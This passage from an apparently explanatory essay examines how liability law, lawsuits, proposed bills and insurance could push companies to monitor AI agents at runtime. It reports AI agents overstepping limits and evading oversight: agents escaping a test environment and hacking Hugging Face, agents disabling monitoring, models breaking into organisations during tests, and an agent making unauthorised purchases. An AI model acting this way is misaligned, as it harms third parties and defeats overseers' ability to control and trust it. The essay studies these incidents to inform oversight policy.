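Causation can also be hard to prove, because a claimant normally has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the only evidence is that a monitor catches 60% of failures, the claimant can argue that it would probably have caught this one. If the monitor catches only 35%, that argument fails in every case, including those where the monitor would have prevented the harm. If the company kept the trace, replaying it through the monitor could show whether the monitor would have caught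 that particular failure.

A ruling like *The T.J. Hooper* therefore seems most likely where an agent could take irreversible actions, a simple rule would have stopped it, and the company ran no check at all. A bank whose agent opened an account without an identity check would be exposed to such a ruling, while a company whose AI office assistant leaked a file in an unforeseen way would have a much better defense.

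### Strict and product liability

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Product liability, the law on harm from defective products, is often described as strict. In the United States, however, a claim about a product's design usually requires evidence that a safer design was feasible, so courts weigh costs and benefits somewhat as they do in negligence cases.

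The table shows what the example company would pay each year if every victim sued and won whenever the law allowed. The totals include the company's own losses, the cost of the monitor, and damages. For negligence, they assume a court would accept this monitor as reasonable care.

| Rule | Without the monitor | With the monitor | Gain from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $400,000 | $505,000 | −$105,000 |
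| Negligence | $1,600,000 | $505,000 | $1,095,000 |
| Strict liability | $1,600,000 | $985,000 | $615,000 |

Both rules lead the company to buy the monitor. Negligence gives it the stronger push, because a careful company escapes damages altogether.

Strict liability has two other advantages. First, it makes the company consider whether to run the agent at all. If the agent earned $900,000 a year before losses, a company that monitored it would make $395,000 under negligence, while outsiders lost $480,000. Under strict liability the company would lose $85,000, so it would stop running the agent. Second, strict liability rewards better detection. An improvement that prevented two more failures would be worth $160,000 to a strictly liable company, but only $40,000 to one that already monitored enough to avoid liability for negligence.

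According to Haykel, American courts have usually treated software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability. Haykel argues that this protection makes less sense for agents, because they act on the world directly. Some courts have begun to depart from this approach. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed, the law firm Dickinson Wright notes in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

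At the September 2026 Senate hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken "all reasonable care". The bill passed its first committee on 19 October and moved to a second, according to Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*.

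### When records help the claimant

In practice, monitoring may raise the chance that the company pays, which has so far been treated as fixed. Monitoring produces traces and alerts, and the claimant in an American lawsuit can usually demand such records before trial, a process called discovery. An alert that staff ignored would be especially damaging.

Suppose a company without a monitor pays for 20% of outsiders' losses, because most victims can't prove what happened. With a monitor, it pays for 50% because the evidence is better.

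| | Outsiders' losses | Share the company pays | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | $1,200,000 | 20% | $240,000 |
| With the monitor | $480,000 | 50% | $240,000 |

The monitor prevents 60% of the harm but leaves the company's liability unchanged. The company therefore compares only its own $240,000 savings with the $345,000 cost, and doesn't buy the monitor. If the share of harm it pays for had stayed at 20%, its liability would have fallen to $96,000 and monitoring would have saved it a net $39,000. The company breaks even if monitoring raises that share to about 28%, so a modest improvement in victims' evidence can deter it from buying.

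Recent events show how a company's own records can expose it to liability. Of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during security tests, two hadn't noticed before Anthropic reviewed its transcripts, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). Without the transcripts, they might never have known they had anyone to sue. After OpenAI published findings that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, California's attorney general cited the findings in a lawsuit against it, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

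Monitoring can also give a company a duty to act on what it learns. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Such a claim is easier to bring against a company that checks its users' activity for warning signs than against one that doesn't.

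The problem is probably smaller than the example suggests. Traces can also clear a company, for instance by showing that its agent did check the applicant's identity. Many companies keep traces anyway, to fix bugs and control costs. Ignorance is also becoming a weaker defense. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, argues that only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could say it didn't know this could happen (reported in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). If courts agree, a company will gain little by not monitoring its agents.

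The 20% and 50% figures are invented, and the real effect probably varies by type of harm. Records matter most when the victim would otherwise have no evidence, as with a loan applicant who suspects discrimination, and less when a payment has plainly gone to the wrong account.

### Three possible remedies

*Presumptions against companies without records.* A court could presume that a company with no trace was at fault unless it proves otherwise. If this raised the share an unmonitored company pays to 50% as well, its liability would be $600,000, and buying the monitor would leave it $255,000 better off. Haykel similarly proposes that if a claimant shows that an agent departed from published best practice, the developer would have to prove that it had complied or had taken reasonable precautions.

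Under the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a party that destroyed them to keep them out of a lawsuit it should have expected. This rule doesn't apply to a company that never recorded anything.

The objections to keeping everything are that a small company might be unable to afford full traces and that the records may contain customers' private data. Landes raises the privacy concern about the New Jersey bill, which would require chatbot providers to keep conversations that could then leak or end up in court. A company could also escape the presumption by storing complete logs that nobody reads.

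*Protected reporting.* The law could bar claimants from using the reports a company files about its own failures, much as airlines' flight data has some protection. If this kept the company's share of losses at 20%, the company would buy the monitor. Victims would find it harder to prove their claims than if the records were open, but as a group they would still be better off than with no monitor. Their losses after compensation would fall from $960,000 ($1.2 million less $240,000 recovered) to $384,000 ($480,000 less $96,000 recovered).

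A victim can lose a good case if the report containing the proof is secret, and a company could try to hide evidence by putting it into such a report. A sensible compromise would protect the company's analysis of a failure but leave the original trace open to claimants. That would encourage companies to study their failures, though it would do less to encourage them to record traces. Under a related rule, American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing out that the company improved its precautions after the accident, so a company can add a monitor after a failure without admitting fault.

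A safe harbour gives a company some immunity if it meets set conditions. Haykel describes two proposals from 2025. California's SB 813 would let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them. In return, developers would have to publish details of their systems' limits and failures.

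Haykel objects that certifiers who need customers may compete by being lenient, that an audit may be out of date within months, and that the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. In the example, a monitor that never raises an alarm costs only $45,000 in logging and computation. If it qualified for a safe harbour that removed $240,000 of liability, the company would gain $195,000 by installing it. The working monitor costs $345,000. It would remove the same liability and save the company $240,000 of its own losses, for a gain of only $135,000. To avoid favouring the monitor that never raises an alarm, a safe harbour would have to depend on how many planted failures a monitor catches.

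### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further than the United States in adapting product liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

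Three of its provisions bear on monitoring:

- *Disclosure.* If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- *Presumptions.* The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.
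- *Control after sale.* A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise from its updates, or from a failure to supply safety updates, while the product is under its control.

The directive's preamble gives an example of a broken safety rule in which a product can't log its operation even though another law requires it to. A provider covered by such a law therefore can't gain by leaving the log out. Where no other law requires logging, a company with few records has less to disclose, and the claimant has to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

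The directive puts most of the pressure on model developers and agent providers. A deployer is generally liable only if it also acts as a manufacturer, for example by substantially modifying the agent. Contracts can't exclude liability to the injured person.

Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so the applicant whom the bank's agent wrongly rejected would need another law, and so would a company like Hugging Face. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it. Claims that a deployer was careless therefore depend on each country's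 own law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country missed the deadline, its courts would apply existing national law, reading it in line with the directive as far as they can, because an injured person generally can't rely on an EU directive directly against a private company. Older agents stay under the earlier rules unless a substantial modification makes them count as new products. Agents change often, so lawyers will probably argue about which updates are substantial.

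### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and the case directly concerns missing monitoring. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

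IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims in the state's lawsuit. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

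The fines might be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, much less than the estimated value of the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. If each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the attack counted, the fines would total $85 million. The state is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

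California's suit against OpenAI seeks a court order that would force the company to put monitoring systems and secure test environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order could matter more than the money at stake. If California won it, other developers would have reason to act before a state sued them. The order would be a less direct precedent for a bank or retailer, because the case concerns a developer's testing of unusually dangerous models.

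California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Part of the state's case rests on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its tests well. A company that had made no such assurances would be safer from that part of the claim, so suits like this could make companies more careful about what they promise as well as what they do.

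Two other suits are under way, according to Dickinson Wright. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

### Three proposals in Congress

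Dickinson Wright wrote in November 2026 that the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Three proposals would change that in different ways.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or misuse a system | Harm from defective AI products | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not law |
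| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking by agents | Announced on 1 October 2026; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft in December 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act (S.2937), from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products. Claimants could sue for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty or strict liability, according to Mondaq. For a design claim, they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. An agent that holds payments until they pass a check could be that alternative, so the bill might encourage providers to build in monitoring.

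It would do less to encourage deployers to monitor. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was available and solvent, unless the deployer was independently liable. That might weaken the incentive for the company best placed to intervene, such as a bank that bought a sound agent and never turned on its alerts. The outcome would depend on whether courts held the bank independently liable for that omission.

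The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, responds to a gap in the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the current law, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told Johnson he wouldn't rely on a charge under that law. One of its provisions covers damage caused recklessly. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* suggests this provision might apply to a company that deliberately disabled safeguards while leaving its models connected to outside networks, but it requires the initial access to be intentional.

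The bill would apply the hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. According to MeriTalk, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to implement "reasonable safeguards" against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of it. Because "had reason to know" would be enough, a developer couldn't protect itself simply by not looking. A court would still have to decide whether reasonable safeguards include runtime monitoring, probably by weighing costs and risks much as Hand did. The bill wouldn't help the rejected loan applicant, because it covers only hacking.

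The SAFE AI Act is still an early draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it has one Republican backer and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would avoid disputes about intent. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan has also proposed a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Some senators in both parties support liability, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and several Republicans at the September hearing stressed competition with China. Companies therefore can't count on any of these bills passing, but a company buying a monitor to use for several years might reasonably give some weight to the chance that one will.

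### How liability is divided

When a bank's AI agent harms someone, the victim will often seek compensation from the bank first, because its name is on the account. American law generally treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it, so the bank can't blame the agent as if it were a separate person. Dickinson Wright cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about refunds.

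The companies that build or supply the AI agent may be liable too. Dickinson Wright also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a rejected job applicant sued a supplier of AI hiring software for discrimination. The federal judge in California let the applicant argue that the supplier had acted as the employer's legal agent. A victim can also argue that the agent provider sold a defective product or that the model developer was careless.

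Haykel favors putting more of the burden on developers, because the law does the most good when it holds liable whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and users usually lack the expertise and control. This reasoning suits failures that originate in the model, such as breaking out of a test environment. It is less suited to a case where a bank's agent skips an identity check, because the bank knows its own rules and can see the account, while the model developer may see neither. A rule that always held the same company liable would probably get one of these cases wrong.

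Contracts also affect who ultimately pays for an AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for them. The clause doesn't stop a victim who never signed the contract from suing the provider, but it may stop the customer from recovering from the provider what it paid the victim.

In principle, this doesn't have to reduce monitoring. If the provider could prevent a $60,000 loss for $5,000 and the bank would have to spend $20,000, the bank could pay the provider to do it. A large bank might negotiate that, but a small customer will usually have to accept the standard terms and may be unable to tell whether the provider kept its promise. The AI LEAD Act would make developers' terms unenforceable if they waived users' rights or unreasonably restricted liability.

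A deployer that skips monitoring may also weaken its own claim against a provider. Suppose a faulty agent costs the bank $1 million, and a court finds the bank half responsible because it had switched off the alerts. By Haykel's count, 12 American states reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's fault, and another 23 do so if the claimant is no more than half at fault. In those 35 states, the bank would recover $500,000. It would recover nothing in the ten states that bar claimants who are at least half at fault, or in the five jurisdictions, including Maryland and Virginia, that bar claimants who are even slightly at fault. Contracts may override these rules, but where the rules apply, they give deployers some reason to monitor even if no outsider sues.

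The same rules could encourage providers to shift responsibility to their customers. In most cases over crashes of partly automated cars, the makers escaped liability because the human driver had failed to supervise, although in August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for one crash. An agent provider might likewise send its customers a stream of alerts and then blame them for missing the important one. Haykel expects this defense to be harder for agent providers to make, because companies sell agents on the promise that nobody needs to watch them.

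### Harm that nobody can prove or pay for

Causation is hard to prove when several companies and agents contributed to a failure. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and no one can sue the agents.

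One proposal is for courts to map who and what contributed to the harm, and to examine the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety design. The safety design would be evidence of whether the people behind the system took enough care, so runtime monitoring would count in a company's favor. Traces would supply much of the map, and a court would have difficulty drawing it without them, so this approach works best alongside a rule that discourages companies from keeping no records.

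Even when the cause is clear, many American courts don't compensate strangers under ordinary negligence law for purely financial losses, with no injury or property damage. Other losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. If an agent did that to 100,000 people, the harm would be over $3 million, yet almost nobody would sue alone. Class actions and suits by attorneys general can combine such claims, so they are important for agents that cause many small losses.

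Even a victim with perfect evidence can collect only what the company has. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it might owe. Take a start-up with $500,000 in assets and a 2% chance each year that its agent will cause outsiders a $10 million loss. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the company can pay at most $500,000, so its expected damages are only $10,000 a year. A monitor that prevented 60% of these losses would reduce the expected harm by $120,000 a year but save the company only $6,000 in damages. Stricter liability rules wouldn't help, because the start-up already stands to lose all its assets.

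A large company can create a similar problem by running risky agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts only sometimes hold the parent liable.

The law can respond by letting victims seek compensation from a wealthier company in the supply chain. If a model developer had to pay when its small customers couldn't, it would have reason to require monitoring in its contracts and cut off customers that refused. It might also refuse to serve small companies, including careful ones. The law could also require companies to show, before they deploy a high-risk agent, that they can pay for harm from their own assets or through insurance.

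## Whether insurers will require monitoring

Liability insurance replaces the uncertain cost of a lawsuit with a yearly premium. If insurers charged less to companies that monitored their AI agents, or refused to cover companies that didn't, monitoring could spread without a new law. Insurers helped make electrical equipment safer in this way, and they probably had some effect on computer security. So far, most insurers have tried to avoid the risk from AI agents rather than supervise it.

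### From application to claim

Insurance can also discourage monitoring. A company has less reason to take care once someone else bears its losses, a problem known as moral hazard. In the running example, the monitor with the 2% false-alarm rate costs $345,000 a year and prevents $240,000 of the company's own losses and $720,000 of outsiders' losses. If the law made the company pay for all the harm to outsiders and it had no insurance, it would buy the monitor and gain $615,000. But if a policy paid every outsider's claim for a fixed premium, the insurer would get the $720,000 saving, and the company would be $105,000 better off without the monitor.

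An insurer can counter this when the company applies for coverage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) list what the insurer should ask, including whether the agent executes actions or only recommends them and which observability tools the company uses. They also want technical tests, warning that applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, so they have an interest in the market they recommend.

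The insurer can then make monitoring a condition of cover. This is the most direct way to make monitoring standard, but a customer who dislikes the condition can look for a less demanding insurer.

Instead of requiring a monitor, an insurer could offer a discount for using one. Suppose the insurer charges the claims it expects plus 25%. The company's premium would be $1.5 million without the monitor and $600,000 with it. A discount of just over $105,000, or 7%, would make the monitor worth buying. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for good security, according to Trout and colleagues, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. The insurer could also have the company pay the first $10,000 of each claim. Preventing 12 claims would then save the company another $120,000, which is enough to make the monitor worth buying.

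But premiums reflect only the damages that companies pay. If outsiders recovered 12.5% of their losses, the premium without the monitor would be $187,500, and the discount would have to be 56%. Insurance therefore has most of the weaknesses of liability law.

During the policy, the company could keep its discount but set the alarm threshold so high that the alarm almost never sounded. The insurer can prevent this only if it sees data from the agent or tests the monitor again. Car insurance offers some encouraging evidence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study which found that American drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount were already safer than average and then became 30% safer.

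Finally, when the insurer receives a claim, the trace helps it decide whether the policy covers the loss. If the company promised to run a monitor but switched it off, the insurer might refuse to pay. The threat of refusal encourages companies to be careful, but an actual refusal could leave the victim without compensation.

### Exclusions and early cover in 2026

Few insurers were in a position to require monitoring or reward it in 2026. As of March, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to losses from AI agents came from policies that didn't mention AI, Trout and colleagues report. Such a policy may still cover an agent's mistake, but an insurer that hasn't noticed the risk won't ask about monitoring or give a discount for it. Nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, according to one survey, but only one in five businesses in another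 survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Insurers have responded mainly by excluding AI from coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own. State regulators had approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions by April, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

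The standard clause defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content, including text and code. This definition covers both a chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that sends payments. It also doesn't distinguish a closely monitored agent from an unmonitored one, so the insurer doesn't reward monitoring.

An exclusion removes moral hazard. If the company in the example lost its cover but still had to pay for all the harm to outsiders, it would buy the monitor to protect itself. An exclusion has this effect only on companies with enough assets to lose.

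CSIS calls the trend regulation "by withdrawal" and argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. That seems too strong for agents, because in the Gravitee surveys described earlier, the share of organisations with more than 150 agents more than doubled between April and October 2026, after the exclusions had begun. Many companies either don't know about the gap in their cover or accept it.

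Some insurers do sell affirmative cover, which explicitly covers AI losses. They may add it to a cyber policy, often with a lower limit for AI, or sell a separate policy for problems such as invented answers and leaked data. Limits reach $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider 10 to 100 times too low for the largest deployments. Start-ups in this market include AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, according to an AIUC employee's post for the Institute for Law & AI.

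More than 90% of business leaders in a report by the Geneva Association, an insurance-industry research body, wanted cover designed for generative AI, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But an extra 10% may not fund much monitoring, particularly for a small customer.

### AIUC-1 and the terms of actual policies

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025 and revises every quarter. To meet it, an agent must reach minimum scores in tests that independent assessors repeat quarterly. Trout and colleagues compare it with the international standard ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, and find that none of the other three sets minimum scores. AIUC staff contributed to the comparison, though the other co-authors reviewed it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Rajiv Dattani and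 Rune Kvist disclose that Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC.

Some of AIUC-1's requirements are a narrow kind of runtime monitoring. For example, it requires filters that check whether the source material supports an agent's answer, to limit invented answers. These filters work while the agent is running, but they wouldn't detect a bank's agent skipping an identity check. The quarterly tests show how an agent behaves under test conditions, and a company could pass them without monitoring its agent between tests.

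ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has obtained insurance for an agent certified under AIUC-1. This case doesn't show whether the insurer would have refused to cover an agent without a monitor, or charged more for it.

It is unclear whether any insurer requires runtime monitoring or charges less for it. Staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, who would be well placed to know, co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The paper recommends that underwriters ask about observability and collect data from agents during the policy, but it doesn't name a policy that requires runtime monitoring or costs less because of it. Such policies may exist, since insurers often negotiate terms privately. The claim that insurers will make monitoring standard is still a prediction, and some of the people making it sell AI insurance.

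### When insurance reduces harm

Trout offers a model for judging such predictions. Insurance makes a company less careful, and this moral hazard grows with the policy limit. The insurer's efforts to reduce claims counteract it. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, insurance reduces harm overall, which Trout calls a "net regulatory effect".

Insurance can make a company more careful only if the company was taking too little care before it bought the insurance. If courts made the company pay for all the harm it caused and its managers judged risks correctly, it would already take the right amount of care, and insurance could only make it less careful. Trout therefore first looks for reasons why a company takes too little care. It may be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it would owe), expect a government bailout, be racing its competitors, or have managers who are overconfident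 about rare disasters.

Insurance could give more reason to monitor to the start-up with $500,000 in assets and a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. Without insurance, monitoring would save it only $6,000 a year in expected damages. If it had to insure the whole $10 million, its premium would include $200,000 of expected claims, and monitoring would reduce that by $120,000. The start-up wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to protect assets it doesn't have. Trout therefore thinks insurance usually needs a mandate to have this effect.

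The second step asks whether the insurer will make the effort. Trout identifies several conditions that help:

- *Clear and strict liability.* If a company can escape liability through legal manoeuvres, its insurer may find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to prevent accidents.
- *Large policies.* Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.
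- *Specialised insurers.* They know the technology better. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, also have a direct interest in reducing losses.
- *Limited competition.* An insurer with few rivals keeps more of the benefit of making its customers safer.

Most companies that deploy agents fail these tests. The largest AI policies have limits half as high as the level at which insurers start to watch closely, and American claims against deployers usually depend on negligence. Trout argues that under negligence rules, a dominant insurer would want all its customers to meet the industry's usual standard but might resist raising it, because a higher standard would make more of them liable. Such an insurer might oppose monitoring until most companies had it, then require it.

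The start-ups have the advantage of being specialised. According to Trout, even Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* is sceptical of insurers as regulators, accept that specialists can reduce losses. Their objections apply more to ordinary insurers, which may underprice risk to gain customers, fail to coordinate, or encourage box-ticking that protects a company in court without making it safer. They also describe free riding. If one insurer pays to help a customer install a good monitor, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium the next year.

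Evidence from pollution insurance fits the model. For rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, insurance seems to have reduced harm. For frequent, minor pollution, studies found a weak benefit or an increase in harm. The example's 20 failures a year are more like minor pollution than an oil spill.

Trout's proposal therefore leaves deployers out. It would require only a few leading AI developers to insure against named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more, and would bar them from using insurers that they own. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse much of this coverage at limits well above $500 million, so the developers might have to form a mutual. Trout thinks a broader mandate with limits of around $100 million would achieve little.

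### Live data and prices based on traces

Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about deployers, provided insurers change how they work. In the first of two stages they suggest, assessors would audit each company, give it time to fix any problems and then check again, with new tests every quarter. A company that didn't fix the problems might face a higher premium or lose its cover. This would be expensive, but insurers would learn which controls reduce claims.

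Later, model developers and cloud companies would send insurers data directly. An insurer could see which tools an agent used, how often it took high-impact actions, and whether human approval checkpoints were working. The insurer could then charge by usage, as some car insurers charge by the mile, and notice if a customer switched off its safeguards.

A model developer may see only part of a run when another company built the agent, so insurers would still need the deployer's own traces. Those traces may contain private data and could help a claimant in court.

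Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tested whether traces could in principle set the price. Their method sorts each action in a trace into a class, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then scores the action for how far damage could spread, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the run and how clearly the agent caused it. It multiplies the result by a score for irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing adds no risk. Finally, it combines the trace's total score with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the loss the insurer would have to pay. The premium is

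(1 + θ) × *expected loss* + λ × *tail loss*

where θ is the insurer's markup, tail loss is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is how much the insurer charges for bearing it.

Xu and colleagues tested this on five simulated sets of 5,000 runs, with four types of customer. When every customer of the same product paid the same price, the price was off by an average of $17,700 per run. Using traces to set prices cut the average error to $569. Under the uniform price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then left, and the price rose for everyone else.

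The size of the improvement partly reflects how the researchers tested it. Insurers don't yet have an adequate history of claims for agents, so the researchers calculated the "true" losses from much the same trace and customer information that they used to set the prices. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. On real coding runs, the trace score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

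More accurate premiums didn't reduce losses. Losses fell only when the same scores triggered a review or another control before the agent acted. On 1,000 real coding traces, this cut the estimated tail loss by 72%, to about $3,100, with reviews of 18.8% of runs. A panel of AI reviewers gave the same protection but had to review 51.3%. An insurer that collects traces only to set prices would therefore price its policies more accurately without reducing accidents, unless the prices led customers to intervene.

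### What happened in cyber insurance

People who expect insurers to require monitoring often point to multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Cyber insurers came to treat it as a minimum requirement. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says insurers' nervousness in the 2010s made it standard in the industry. Trout and colleagues imply a later date. They argue that underwriters might have reduced the ransomware attacks that raised premiums in 2020 and 2021 if they had pushed for it much earlier.

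A firm requirement is more plausible at the later date. Insurers have more power to impose conditions when cover is scarce and expensive, as it was after those attacks, and they tend to relax those conditions when competing for customers. If AI insurance follows the same pattern, insurers may start to insist on monitoring only after a run of large losses.

Endpoint detection is a closer parallel to runtime monitoring. This software checks a company's computers for signs of an intruder and can disconnect an infected machine from the network. Like multi-factor authentication and reliable backups, it can earn a company a discount from insurers. That is good evidence that insurers will offer discounts for some kind of monitoring, but it doesn't show that nearly all of them require it.

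It is harder to say whether these conditions reduced losses. Trout reports that cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, jumped in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to its earlier level. But premiums had risen sharply in the meantime, which can lower the ratio even if losses don't fall. For example, if an insurer that collects $100 million and pays out $70 million doubles its prices and still pays out $70 million, its loss ratio falls from 70% to 35%.

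Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of cyber insurers have loss ratios more than 20% below the market's, and that the gap between them and the worst quarter grew from 53 to 74 percentage points between 2019 and 2020. They attribute much of this to stricter selection and better advice to customers. The comparison alone can't show that, because the insurers are ranked by loss ratio, so the best quarter would look better even if luck explained all the differences.

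A survey of German businesses is somewhat stronger evidence. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and by about 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their customers safer, or they may have accepted safer companies to begin with.

Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), citing the cyber insurance market, that holding developers liable may not be the most effective way to make AI safe. They returned to the argument in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), after California had passed a law that requires large AI companies to report their risks but doesn't focus on liability.

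Two parts of their case, as Trout summarises it, matter most for monitoring. First, cyber insurers struggle to judge how secure a particular company is, so they rely on crude facts such as its size and industry. An AI insurer that did the same would charge a company the same premium with or without a monitor. Second, insurers sometimes hire lawyers who keep claimants from getting damaging findings about a breach. That reduces what the insurer pays but stops other companies from learning what went wrong. An AI insurer that took the same approach might prefer its customers not to have detailed traces.

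Trout replies that insurers don't need accurate prices to impose simple conditions, as they did with multi-factor authentication. This is a good answer for controls that are either on or off. A requirement to have "a monitor" would also be easy to check, but a company could satisfy it with one that catches almost nothing, and insurers face the same lemons problem as other buyers. Insurers would do better to require something specific, such as holding every payment above a set amount until it passes a check.

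### Underwriters Laboratories

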